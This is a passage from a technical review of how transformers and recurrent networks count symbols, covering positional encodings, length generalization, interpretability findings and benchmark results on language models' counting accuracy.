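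Networks with high accuracy on the training distribution also used different reference tokens. The best network used the start token and remained accurate on strings of 300 tokens and on strings with three regions. A network without a start token used the closing brackets instead. It handled shorter strings but failed on strings with three regions because it relied on there being four closing brackets. If the read-out depends on the ratio of 1s to closing brackets, 12 ones with three brackets give the same result as 16 ones with four. Another network used the 0s, which made up about half of every string, and failed on shorter strings but not on strings with fewer regions.

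### Distances learned in training

A model can reasonably learn a fixed offset if the relevant tokens are always in the same places during training. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where selecting tokens by position and selecting them by content both fit the data. A trigger token occurs twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In training, the same number of irrelevant tokens precedes each trigger. With three before each, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is always at position 5, so a head can ignore the tokens' content and attend to position 5.

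This shortcut can work perfectly in training and still fail when the gaps differ. With one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five before the second, the second trigger is again at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. Kawata and colleagues prove for a simplified one-layer model that sufficiently varied training gaps lead to content-based attention, while too little variety leads to the positional shortcut. To measure variety, they divide the probability of each gap length by that length, then divide the largest result by the sum of all the results. A single gap length gives a ratio of 1, and ten equally likely lengths from 10 to 19 give 0.14. Lower ratios favor content-based attention, and the ratio has to be lower when there are more possible triggers.

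Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, varied the distance between two control tokens while keeping the context of their eight-layer transformers at 256 tokens. The first control token marked the ten tokens before it for copying, and the second marked where the copy should begin. In training, the two were 15 to 25 tokens apart. In a second version of the task, the transformers had to copy only the even numbers among the ten tokens.

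Models with NoPE, ALiBi and RoPE all reached high accuracy at the training distances. At other distances, NoPE generalized best and RoPE worst in both versions, even though the fixed context kept all of RoPE's rotation angles within the range covered in training. Training on more distances helped every model, but the range of new distances a model could handle grew more slowly than the range it trained on.

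The curves show the best of five runs for each encoding, though the differences between runs were reportedly minor. NoPE's advantage also depends on model size. In small networks, NoPE had trouble learning to copy even at the training distances, while RoPE and ALiBi were much more stable.

The experiment shows that an explicit positional encoding can limit a model's search to familiar distances, which would also make counting scattered symbols less accurate. But it provides little evidence about counting itself, because copying is a form of retrieval, in which each output token has a single source.

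Copying may involve counting positions. Nevermann and Gros suggest that the model could find the control token, work out how many tokens it has already copied and count back to the next one to copy. They take NoPE's success as confirmation that masked transformers can learn relative positions. But a model could also find the token it has just copied in the source and repeat the token after it, which works at any distance and requires no counting. Repeated numbers would sometimes make this ambiguous. The accuracy curves alone don't show which method the models used.

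### Counting characters since the last line break

Attention by position works well when the tokens to be counted form one unbroken stretch. For example, in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line ends, so it needs the number of characters since the last line break. Every token since that line break counts toward the total, and the line break marks where the stretch starts.

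*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces this calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. It first describes a simplified version with one attention head. The head gives each token after the line break a fixed weight, say 0.1, and gives the line break the rest. If the line break has a value of zero and every other token's value is its length, tokens of three, five and four characters produce $0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.2$, a tenth of the correct total. Because the line break takes the remaining weight, attention produces a scaled sum of the lengths instead of their average. With a weight of 0.1, this works for only ten tokens, which together use all the weight.

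The real model covers longer lines with several heads that have staggered offsets. Each attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent ones. One first-layer head switches after about four tokens. Before the switch, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. Afterwards, it favours about 40, with an adjustment for short or long tokens. No single head gives a good count over the whole line, but the sum of their outputs does. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in character count, and eleven in the first two layers account for 97%.

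Later heads compare this count with the line width. The model stores both along curves in a space of a few dimensions, and a head's query and key matrices rotate one curve against the other so that the attention score is highest when the count is slightly below the width. Several such heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, which lets the model estimate how many characters remain. Replacing the stored count with the average vector for another count changed the model's prediction of a line break accordingly, which confirms that the model uses the representation.

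The method also depends on content, because the heads have to recognize the line break, and other characters can disrupt this. The characters "@@" mark a new starting point in listings of changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted them into ordinary text, some of the heads attended to them as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the end of the line correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

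The count is also approximate at first. After the second layer, classifiers that predicted it from the activations had a typical error of five characters, which would make most answers to a query count wrong. The staggered heads also can't count only the a's in a line, because they include every token in the stretch.

### Attention from positions alone

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, went further and computed queries and keys only from fixed positional encodings. The input values still pass through attention, but they cannot affect the attention weights.

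Positional attention suits calculations that follow the same steps for any input. To find the smallest of eight numbers, a network can compare neighbouring pairs in the first layer, the four smaller numbers in the second, and the last two in the third. For $n$ numbers, this takes on the order of $\log n$ layers, while ordinary attention can approximate the answer in one. The experiments covered running sums, running minimums, running medians, sorting, and the largest sum of any consecutive stretch. When the test numbers went beyond the training range, the positional networks' errors grew much less than those of standard transformers.

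A running sum can count how often a symbol has appeared so far. If a is 1 and every other letter is 0, the running sum for "a a b b a c c d a" is 1 2 2 2 3 3 3 3 4. To compute it, position $i$ only needs to average the first $i$ values with equal weights and multiply by $i$. So attention that ignores content can count a symbol known in advance. If the symbol changes from one query to the next, the MLP has to pick it out, as in the Histogram solution.

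Positional networks did poorly on a task where each lookup determines where to look next. The model has to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol, take the symbol after it and repeat the process up to three times. Standard transformers learned this with three layers, while positional networks needed more layers and still generally did worse. Both kinds did badly when the test used new symbols.

Positional networks did not always struggle to select by content. In another experiment, the input listed category names with numbers and ended with a request, such as finding the minimum across four named categories. The positional networks did better than standard ones, even with new category names and larger numbers. Presumably, their attention could carry the request to every place in the list, where the MLP checked whether the names matched. The input length stayed fixed in these experiments because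 the positional encodings did not extend to longer inputs.

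## How similar classes and similar symbols lower accuracy

Even if attention weights every relevant token equally, similarity can still lower accuracy. Two classes of sequences may contain a symbol at nearly the same rate, which limits the accuracy of any classifier. Two symbols may also look or mean nearly the same, which lowers accuracy only if the model confuses them.

### The best accuracy any classifier could reach

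Suppose that each sequence belongs to one of two equally likely classes. In one class, every symbol is a marker with probability 0.5, and in the other with probability 0.6. The classes don't differ in any other way. A sequence of $n$ symbols with $K$ markers is then

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{K}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^{n-K}$$

times as likely in the 0.6 class as in the 0.5 class. The best possible classifier picks the class that makes the sequence more likely, so it chooses the 0.6 class when more than about 55% of the symbols are markers. The order of the symbols carries no information.

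With 100 symbols, the cutoff lies between 55 and 56 markers. By chance, 14% of the sequences from the 0.5 class fall above it and 18% of those from the 0.6 class fall below it, so the best possible accuracy is about 84%. No architecture or amount of training can do better, because the misclassified sequences have marker counts more typical of the other class.

For rates of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12+\delta$, the expected counts differ by $\delta n$, while the standard deviation of the count within each class is about $\sqrt{n}/2$. The best accuracy is therefore about $\Phi(\delta\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

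| Marker rates | 100 symbols | 400 symbols | 2,500 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 and 0.55 | 69% | 84% | 99% |
| 0.5 and 0.52 | 58% | 66% | 84% |

When the gap is halved, reaching the same accuracy takes four times as many symbols. On the last pair, 58% is the best possible score with 100 symbols, but with 2,500 symbols the best possible is 84%, so a score of 58% indicates a flaw in the model. The test also has to be large enough, because with only 100 test sequences the standard error is about five points, which makes 58% hard to distinguish from guessing.

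A score near the ceiling doesn't show that a model counts exactly. Suppose its count of 100 symbols has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. It would answer a query count correctly only about 8% of the time but still reach 76% accuracy on the first pair of classes. The model also needs only a share rather than a total, as in the majority task.

### Majority tests near a tie

Hardly any published experiments train transformers on classes that differ only in how often a symbol occurs, so there is little to compare with this table. *Monotone Learning with Rectified Wire Networks* (2018) shows how such a comparison works for another type of network. The paper uses two classes of strings that contain four letters equally often but arrange them differently. The best possible classifier gets 95.1% of 12-letter strings and 99.1% of 25-letter strings right, and the trained networks scored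 6 and 3 percentage points lower, respectively.

The closest tests of language models ask which of two labels is more common in a list. A perfect counter would score 100% however small the margin. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models lists of 2,000 short texts, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other. The models had to work out each label themselves, for example whether a phrase was positive or negative. To keep this step easy, the researchers used only texts that two of the models had classified correctly when shown one at a time.

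They also calculated how accurate a simple tally would be. If a model labelled each text correctly with probability 0.9 and added up the labels without mistakes, it would count 1,080 for the majority label on average, with a standard deviation of 13.4. A tie at 1,000 is six standard deviations away, so the tally would almost never pick the wrong label. The 13 models that gave a valid answer more than half the time did much worse, with accuracy ranging from 55% for Llama 4 Scout to 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

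Chen and colleagues also varied the split from 90/10 to 55/45 and the number of texts from 100 to 2,000. When the majority texts were grouped in the middle or at the end, accuracy generally fell as the split became more even and the lists got longer. A simple tally that classified each text with 90% accuracy would do better on longer lists. At a 55/45 split, it would identify the majority about 88% of the time for 100 texts and almost always for 2,000.

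Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst of seven text orders, and it was usually highest when the majority texts came first. Chen and colleagues read the written reasoning behind 222 wrong answers. In 72% of cases, the reasoning mainly covered consecutive texts from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. In a shuffled list, the first 200 texts would have the same majority as the whole list about 92% of the time, but if all 900 minority texts come first, the first 200 are all from the minority. Much of the failure therefore comes from not reading the whole list. Written reasoning may leave out some of what a model does, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was right in all 18 cases where it mentioned every text.

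Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, changed the frequency gap in a task from *RULER* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs. The models had to find the ten most common words in a list. Average accuracy in English was 36.4% when those words occurred 30 times each and all others 3 times, but close to zero when the counts were 20 and 10. An exact counter would get both versions right. The smaller gap hurt accuracy even though the second version, at the same input length, contained fewer different words and so fewer wrong words to choose from.

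### Why neighbouring large counts blur

Older image models provide some of the clearest measurements of accuracy by size of gap. *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models* (2018) found that accuracy fell as the numbers of two kinds of object approached each other, with ratios of 8:9, 9:10 and 10:11. The decline followed Weber's law, which, as *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) explains, makes the smallest noticeable difference proportional to the quantity itself. *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'* (2019) fitted the accuracy of two other image networks with a formula equivalent to

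$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n_1-n_2}{w\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2}}\right),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two numbers and $w$ measures how imprecise the estimates are. Doubling both numbers changes nothing. With $w = 0.14$, accuracy is 84% for 55 against 45 and also for 1,100 against 900. None of these networks was a transformer. But *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found a similar decline near a tie in seven language models that compared written quantities, a task that requires no counting.

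Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, measured how well the language models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B separate neighbouring counts internally. They scattered one to ten short records, each giving a city's score, through passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked the models to give the number of records without reasoning first. For each pair of neighbouring counts, they averaged the activation vectors at the position just before the answer and took the direction from one average to the other. They projected the vectors from other passages onto this direction. Relative noise is the spread of the projections within a count, divided by the distance between the two counts' averages.

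Relative noise was about eight times as high for the pairs 8–9 and 9–10 as for 1–2 and 2–3. The estimated ratios were 7.9 for Qwen and 8.6 for Gemma, with 95% intervals that together run from about 4 to 15. An eightfold increase in the spread, from 0.2 to 1.6 times the distance between the averages, lowers the accuracy of a cutoff halfway between them from 99% to 62%.

Shan and colleagues mainly found shrinking distances, although they suspect that noise builds up as attention collects more records. At the large counts, the distance between neighbouring averages was 6% of its small-count value in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. The spread changed much less, falling by 35% in Qwen and rising by 25% in Gemma.

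The attention weights in CountAttend get closer together in a similar way as the count grows. If a start token's share of attention is $1/(c+1)$ for $c$ matches, the steps between neighbouring shares shrink to 8% of their original size over the same range of counts. That figure lies between the two measured values. On a logarithmic scale, the steps would shrink only to 20%. But other curves would fit two numbers equally well, and the experiment did not test whether the models use this direction to produce their answers.

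*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar pattern for written numbers from 1 to 1,000 in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors for larger numbers lay closer together, roughly on a logarithmic scale, but each larger number's vectors varied slightly less across five sentences. In people and animals, the spread grows with the number. Cacioli's measure reflects differences between sentences, not random noise, and the models did not have to count anything.

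To describe how accuracy falls with the count $N$, Shan and colleagues assume that the error of the model's estimate, measured in units of the count, grows in proportion to $N$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the error at a count of one, the rounded estimate is right with probability

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2sN}\right)-1 .$$

Crowded averages lower accuracy even if the spread of the vectors stays constant. When fitted separately at each passage length, the formula accounts for about 86% of the variation in median accuracy across twelve groups of models. But as the number of records grows, accuracy falls more steeply than the formula predicts. For passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy was 100% at three records, 30% at ten and 0% at twenty. If $s$ is set to match the 30%, the formula gives 80% at three and 15% at twenty. One possible reason is that the formula doesn't account for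 systematic under- or overcounting.

### One banana among nine apples

An intruder test checks whether a model counts only the requested symbol. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small language models how often "apple" appears in two lists of ten words separated by spaces. The first list repeated "apple" ten times, and the second replaced the fifth "apple" with "banana".

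| Model | Answer for ten apples | Answer for nine apples and a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 8 |

All five models got the second list wrong. But three of them also miscounted ten apples, so their errors are weak evidence of the banana's effect. Only the 3B Qwen model gave the answer we would expect if it had counted the banana as an apple. With commas between the words, Llama 3.2 3B was the only one of the three weaker models to answer correctly.

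Venkatesh then moved the banana through the list and repeated the test with the two models that could count ten apples. Both answered 10 unless the banana was at position 6, 7 or 9. The main text describes this as an advantage for the end of the list, but position 8 doesn't fit. The 7B model's result also conflicts with the table above, where the model answered 8 with the banana in fifth place.

Both models detected intruders more easily when there were more of them. In a list of ten, they stopped answering 10 once there were two bananas, though their new answer could still have been wrong. The threshold was three intruders in a list of eight and one in a list of twelve. Both models correctly answered 0 for a list of bananas and 1 for a list with a single apple, so they didn't simply count all the words.

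The test provides little evidence that similar meanings cause the error. "Car" and "seven" mean nothing like "apple", but both models needed two of them as well. Only the nonsense word "xyz" was enough on its own. The 3B model's attention also distinguished the banana from the apples, giving it two to four times the weight of an apple in 10 of 36 layers. More likely, a long run of one word leads the model towards answering with the length of the list. Each model also gave identical answers in ten repeated runs, so every entry in the table is effectively a single observation.

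### Counting cities, chemicals and phone numbers

*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tests whether the kind of item a model counts affects its accuracy. In its benchmark, WhatCounts, a model has to count the items in a list. Each list contains only one kind of item: addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers, or symbols such as emojis. The items are separated by vertical bars, and none are repeated. There are 80 lists for each kind of item, with 7 to 650 items per list.

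The semantic gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on its best class and on its worst. It was 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2, so the paper's headline figure of over 40% applies only to o3. If all six classes were equally easy, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 points, given 80 lists per class and accuracy near 50%. The gaps for DeepSeek and Kimi are therefore weak evidence that class affects accuracy, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps for o3 and Claude.

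The researchers tried to rule out several other explanations:

- Telling the models which separator the list used hardly changed the gaps for o3 and Claude, and neither did putting tags around every item.
- When asked to add the tags themselves, all the models except o3 did better than at counting. They could usually find where each item began and ended, although accuracy still varied between classes.
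- With lists of equal length in tokens, all gaps exceeded 25 points. But a chemical name averages 41 tokens and a symbol 3, so a list of 10,000 tokens holds about 240 chemicals or 3,500 symbols. This control removes the difference in text length but introduces a large difference in the counts.
- Shuffling the tokens within each item changed accuracy substantially. When the prompt also named the separator, however, the results were close to those for intact items.

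The last result doesn't fit the paper's title well. If meaning determined accuracy, scrambling the items should have affected accuracy even when the model knew the separator. The researchers take the result as a sign that the models respond to the tokens' statistics rather than their meaning. They did not run this test on Claude because they had no access to its tokenizer.

The study compared Tulu 2 13B, an open language model, with six versions fine-tuned on data unrelated to counting. These versions came from three datasets of about 60,000 examples each, with two training methods per dataset. Overall accuracy stayed between 20% and 22%, but accuracy on individual classes changed more. It rose from 20% to as much as 30% on phone numbers and fell from 16% to as little as 9% on addresses. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, no version's score changed by more than 2.5 points.

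Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the failures unpredictably, but their samples are too small to establish this for most classes. The difference between two accuracies near 20%, each based on 80 lists, has a standard error of about six points if the results are independent. Two versions trained on the same data with different methods differed by 7 points on phone numbers, almost as much as the shifts that the researchers attribute to the data. GSM8K scores vary less because the test has over a thousand questions. The drop for addresses is more convincing because it appeared in all six versions.

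### Did the models learn a general counting procedure?

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that language models only approximate algorithms, since a real counting algorithm would work equally well for any kind of item. Other results also suggest that accuracy depends on what is being counted. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) had GPT-4 count one of the two words that made up a random list. With 20 items, it was right 48% of the time for "mango" among "peach" and 30% for "airedale" among "aspidistra" (500 lists per pair). Rewording the question about mangoes raised accuracy from 48% to 76%, a larger effect than changing the words in the list.

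In that experiment, GPT-4 was right 12.4% of the time on lists of 30 items with the original wording, which is less often than if it had always answered 15 (14.4%). In WhatCounts, more than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten. Both results suggest that the models were often estimating.

The activations of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B also depend on what the models are counting. Shan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the count from the models' activations on passages with city records. When the models answered directly, replacing the cities with flowers lowered the classifier's accuracy by 17 points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma.

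These findings are strong evidence against an exact procedure that ignores content, at least in the models tested. They don't rule out a shared procedure that is less precise for some items than for others. Suppose a model estimates a count of 100 with a standard deviation of 1 for cities and 2 for chemicals. After rounding, it would be right 38% of the time for cities and 20% for chemicals, even though it used the same method for both and was usually within a few percent of the true count. Scoring answers only as right or wrong therefore exaggerates small differences in precision. Reporting the average error as well would show how large those differences are.

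Differences in accuracy can also arise when the model produces the answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4 counted more accurately when the correct answer was a common number, such as 100, than when it was a rarer one, such as 83. A bias toward common numbers could lead a model to give the wrong answer even when its internal count is correct. This bias alone would not explain the gap between classes, because WhatCounts draws the list lengths for every class from the same ranges.

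A tool that counts exactly does not remove the gap either. When Ríos-García and colleagues let models use Python, accuracy rose but the semantic gap widened. The models had to submit the whole list with the count, so they could still make mistakes in copying the items or deciding whether to use the tool. Even a perfect counting procedure can therefore give different results for different kinds of items if the steps around it depend on what the items are.

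## What happens when test sequences differ from training sequences

A network can count perfectly on sequences like those in its training data and still fail on others. How it fails depends on how the test sequences differ, because each kind of difference takes a different part of the network outside its training range. Suppose a network has learned to count the a's in nine-letter sequences such as "a a b b a c c d a".

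Suppose a model trained on nine-letter sequences is tested on a 90-letter sequence with four a's. The positional encoding has to represent positions or distances that never occurred in training. Attention also has to divide its weight among more tokens. If it weights them equally, the a's get 4/90 of the weight instead of 4/9, so a read-out that learned to multiply by nine returns 0.4 instead of 4.

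If the sequence still has nine letters but eight of them are a's, the positions are familiar and the problem moves to the output stage. A classifier was never trained to output 8, and a network that inverts attention weights was never trained on an input of 1/8. If that network was trained on counts up to four and extrapolates linearly from its outputs at weights of 1/3 and 1/4, it returns 5.5 instead of 8.

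Replacing every a with an e changes neither the length of the sequence nor the count, but training never adjusted the vector for e. In inventory-based counting, the MLP also has no unit for e. Relation-based counting is more likely to work, because attention only has to detect that the e's are alike.

A network can fail even when every length, count and symbol is familiar, if the proportions change. Suppose all training sequences contain two b's. To count the a's, the network can use the b's as its reference and return twice the ratio of a's to b's. For "a a b c a c c d a", which has only one b, it returns 8 instead of 4. The bracket-counting network that used the 0s as its reference had this weakness.

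Many tests combine these changes, since longer sequences usually contain larger counts as well.

### Counting beyond fifty

Chang and Bisk designed tasks that separate some of these changes. They trained masked transformers with one, two or four layers, 1,024 dimensions and eight heads. The networks gave an answer at every position, and every number was a single token. To keep new positions from causing the failures, they started the position numbers at a random value in each training sequence, so that short sequences also trained the high position numbers.

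| Task | Example | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | a a a → 1 2 3 | up to 50 a's | 51 to 100 a's |
| Helper token | as above, but also b b b → 1 2 3 | up to 50 a's and 100 b's | 51 to 100 a's |
| Shifted start | 10 a a a → 10 11 12 13 | up to 50 a's, answers up to 100 | 51 to 100 a's |
| Modular | the count's remainder after division by 10 | up to 50 a's | 51 to 100 a's |
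| Selective | a b a → 1 1 2, with ten symbols | up to 50 tokens | 51 to 100 tokens |
| Selective and modular | the selective count's remainder after division by 4 | up to 64 tokens | 65 to 128 tokens |

In the plain task, numbers above 50 never occur as answers in training, so Chang and Bisk added the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 100 to the training data. The networks learned to recite it perfectly, but they still scored 0% on counts above 50 with every positional encoding. Reciting only requires knowing which number comes next, but the input in the counting task is a row of a's, so the network has no previous answer to add one to.

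The other tasks avoid this problem because every count in the test also appears in training. With a helper token, the network learns all the numbers by counting b's and has to apply them to a's. With a shifted start, every answer up to 100 occurs in training, but never after more than 50 a's. Selective counting limits each symbol to ten occurrences, even in the longer test sequences, though high counts are slightly more common there.

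The table shows accuracy on the test range for four-layer networks, with the best of five runs first and the median in brackets. The sinusoidal encoding adds fixed sine waves of the position to each embedding, and the scalar encoding stores the position as a number in one coordinate.

| Task | NoPE | Sinusoidal | Learned absolute | RoPE | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper token | 100 (100) | 72 (60) | 69 (68) | 100 (100) | 100 (66) |
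| Shifted start | 46 (39) | 49 (37) | 52 (27) | 99 (97) | 84 (31) |
| Modular | 12 (12) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 12 (12) | 12 (10) |
| Selective | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 53 (48) | 98 (95) |
| Selective and modular | 92 (91) | 98 (70) | 97 (95) | 40 (39) | 55 (50) |

No encoding succeeds at everything. RoPE is the only one that handles the shifted start reliably, but it does worst on selective counting, the task closest to counting scattered symbols. In training, nearly all the networks reached close to 100% accuracy on these tasks, except that NoPE and RoPE failed to learn modular counting at all.

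These numbers are upper limits because Chang and Bisk tested each network every 30,000 steps and report its highest score. Accuracy on the longer sequences sometimes rose and then fell, and someone who had only sequences of the training lengths would not know when to stop training.

More layers usually gave better results. With NoPE, accuracy on longer selective sequences rose from 9% with one layer to 94% with two and 100% with four. With RoPE, accuracy on the shifted start rose from 38% to 93% to 99% for the same numbers of layers. But sinusoidal networks scored 69% on selective counting with one layer, 33% with two and 100% with four.

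RoPE's success with the shifted start is also limited. A network trained on up to 50 a's and tested up to 200 was right on only 22% of the new counts. Networks trained on up to 25 were right on 84% of the new counts when the test ended at 50, 31% when it ended at 100, and 11% when it ended at 200. If all the correct answers came before the errors, these three networks counted correctly to about 46, 48 and 45. So they seem to have continued for about twenty a's past their training range, wherever the test ended. A network that had learned to add one for each a should have kept counting correctly beyond that.

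### The first token as a reference

Without a start token, NoPE and RoPE networks scored 2% on the plain task even within the training range. This is due to the averaging described earlier, since every position in a row of a's gets the same average. RoPE doesn't help because it changes the weights but not the values. Adding a start token raised accuracy to 100% within the training range, but accuracy beyond that range stayed at 0%.

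In selective counting, the sequence contains different symbols, and a causal mask lets the network treat the first one as a start token. The first position can attend only to itself, so its vector represents a single symbol, while the vectors at later positions usually mix several. A second layer can recognize the unmixed vector and use it as the fixed reference that turns shares into counts, which explains why NoPE needs two layers. When Chang and Bisk supplied a real start token, one layer was enough. Its accuracy on longer sequences rose from 9% to 99.5% with NoPE and from 11% to 99% with learned absolute positions.

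RoPE gained less from a start token, reaching 68% with one layer and 41% with two. The likely cause is the distortion by distance described earlier. The researchers found that the scores between a given pair of symbols varied most with position in the RoPE network and least in the network with learned absolute positions, which had learned to ignore the encoding.

In modular counting, every token is an a, so the count is the distance from the first token. In the two-layer networks that solved the task, positions with the same last digit had similar internal vectors, so the network could apparently subtract the first position's last digit from the current one's. This method would not work if other letters stood between the a's.

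### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state vector after each, so adding one to a count is the same step after the fifth a as after the five-hundredth. Chang and Bisk trained two classic designs, the simple RNN and the LSTM, which adds gates that control what the state keeps. They also trained S4, Mamba and RWKV-v6, newer designs that can process a whole training sequence in parallel. For each design, the table gives the lowest and highest best-of-five accuracy on the test range among the one-, two- and four-layer versions.

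| Task | RNN | LSTM | S4 | Mamba | RWKV-v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper token | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12–77 | 100 |
| Shifted start | 100 | 100 | 96–100 | 8–100 | 29–94 |
| Modular | 100 | 100 | 98–100 | 11–17 | 8–13 |
| Selective | 85–95 | 100 | 59–73 | 97–100 | 100 |
| Selective and modular | 100 | 100 | 28–38 | 28–61 | 57–83 |

The LSTM solved every task with one layer. The comparison somewhat favours the recurrent models, because Chang and Bisk tuned the learning rate, size and other settings for each of them but used one configuration for all the transformers. This difference in tuning is unlikely to explain why the LSTM had perfect scores while a four-layer transformer needed a different positional encoding for each task.

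The authors suspect that the newer models do worse because they update their state linearly, which makes parallel training possible, but this can't be the whole explanation. Adding one is linear, and so is rotating a two-dimensional state by 36 degrees per token, which counts modulo 10. S4 also has linear updates, and it solved the modular task that Mamba and RWKV failed. More specific limits on each model's updates, or difficulties in training, must also play a part.

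### Longer lists and unseen numbers

Yehudai and colleagues trained networks on the query count task using sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, then tested them on sequences of up to 400 tokens and on a vocabulary of 64. The error rose sharply once sequences were longer than 50 tokens.

The failure at 400 tokens is weak evidence for their conclusion that the networks had not learned a general counting method. The networks used learned absolute positions, so they had no useful vectors for positions 51 to 400. Chang and Bisk removed this obstacle by using random starting positions, and their networks with learned absolute positions then handled selective counting at twice the training length.

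The larger vocabulary causes a similar problem because half of its 64 symbols never appeared in training. Yehudai and colleagues tried two remedies. The tokens are whole numbers, and the first remedy uses their numerical values instead of learned vectors. The second gives each number a random vector that stays fixed during training. Both handled new symbols much better than learned embeddings, and their absolute error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew.

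The random vectors are more informative. A new random vector does not resemble any particular training symbol, but it is about as distinct from the other symbols as they are from each other. An MLP with one unit per symbol could not use such a vector, so the improvement suggests that the networks were comparing tokens with one another.

Keeping the absolute error flat gets easier as the vocabulary grows, though, because the error from always giving the same answer falls. In sequences of 50 tokens, the best constant answer has an average error of about 0.95 for 32 symbols and 0.69 for 64. A flat error is good evidence of counting only if it stays well below these values.

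### Scores that grow with the logarithm of length

Apart from new positions and new symbols, the extra non-matching tokens in a longer sequence can also cause a miscount. CountAttend, as described earlier, needs a higher matching score in longer sequences. A score of 4.6 keeps the total error below one half in sequences of 50 tokens. At the same score, in a sequence of 400 tokens with three matches, the other 397 tokens add almost 4 to the count. The network answers 7 instead of 3, although every token and the correct count are familiar from training.

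A common remedy multiplies all scores by $\log n$. Zhu and Chiang credit the idea to Chiang and Cholak and to Ken Nakanishi, and note that the Qwen language models have used it. If a match has the score $s\ln n$ and every other token has 0, the error becomes

$$(n-c)\,e^{-s\ln n} = \frac{n-c}{n^{s}},$$

which shrinks with length whenever $s$ is greater than 1. To match the score of 4.6 at 50 tokens, $s$ has to be about 1.18. At 400 tokens the score is then 7.05, the error is 0.34, and the answer rounds to the correct 3.

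Scaling doesn't affect a head that gives every token the same weight, because a score of zero remains zero. But it can harm a head whose weights are almost equal. In the majority task on strings of 0s and 1s, for example, attention might give each 1 a weight 1.2 times that of a 0. A network can correct for this by moving its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.545, which makes it right on every string of length 51. The same correction works at all lengths without scaling, but scaling raises the ratio from 1.2 to 1.34 at length 511, so the network reports a majority at 242 ones instead of 256. Its accuracy on random strings of that length would be about 61%.

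### How much room a correct solution has

Zhu and Chiang apply this scaling to all attention scores in their experiments. Their networks have one layer, without residual connections or layer normalization. They define the exact-solution volume as the fraction of weight settings within fixed limits that solve a task on every input of length $n$. This equals the probability that weights chosen at random within those limits solve the task on all such inputs.

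| Task | How the volume changes with length | Accuracy at length 511 |
|---|---|---|
| First: return the first symbol | stays constant | 100% |
| Majority | shrinks as $1/(n\log n)$ | 83% |
| Index: return the symbol at a stated position | shrinks as $1/n^3$ | 60% |
| Parity | zero once the string is long enough | not reported |

From length 51, the longest in training, to length 511, the volume falls by a factor of about 16 for majority and about 1,000 for index. The rate for majority follows from the example above. The cutoff has to fall between two shares that are only $1/n$ apart, and scaling multiplies any difference between the scores by $\log n$. So for a given cutoff, the difference in scores must lie within an interval of width proportional to $1/(n\log n)$.

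Majority on random bits is a demanding test because most strings are close to a tie. At length 511, a network would score 83% if its cutoff were wrong by only about five 1s, or 1% of the length.

Ranking the three learnable tasks by volume gives the correct order, but a random ranking would do so one time in six. Volume also fails to predict the effect of adding sinusoidal positions to the majority network. The network's volume then shrinks as $1/(n^3\log n)$, yet its accuracy at length 511 was 87.5%, slightly better than without positions. The measure treats all weight settings as equally likely, while training starts from particular weights and moves in particular directions. It also treats each length separately, so a setting that counts towards the volume at length 51 may be wrong at 511.

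The analysis did lead to an improvement for index. Part of the volume's decline came from a score error that grew with the square of the position. When Zhu and Chiang changed the network to keep this error bounded, the volume shrank only as $1/n$, and accuracy at length 511 rose from 60% to 85%.

### C-RASP and the rules that should carry over

Another approach asks which rules a transformer can express in a form that does not depend on length. C-RASP, a small programming language by Andy Yang and David Chiang (2024), describes such rules. As Altabaa and colleagues explain it, each position holds some true-or-false values and some whole numbers, and only one operation moves information between positions:

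$$C(i) = \#\,[\,j \le i : B(j)\,].$$

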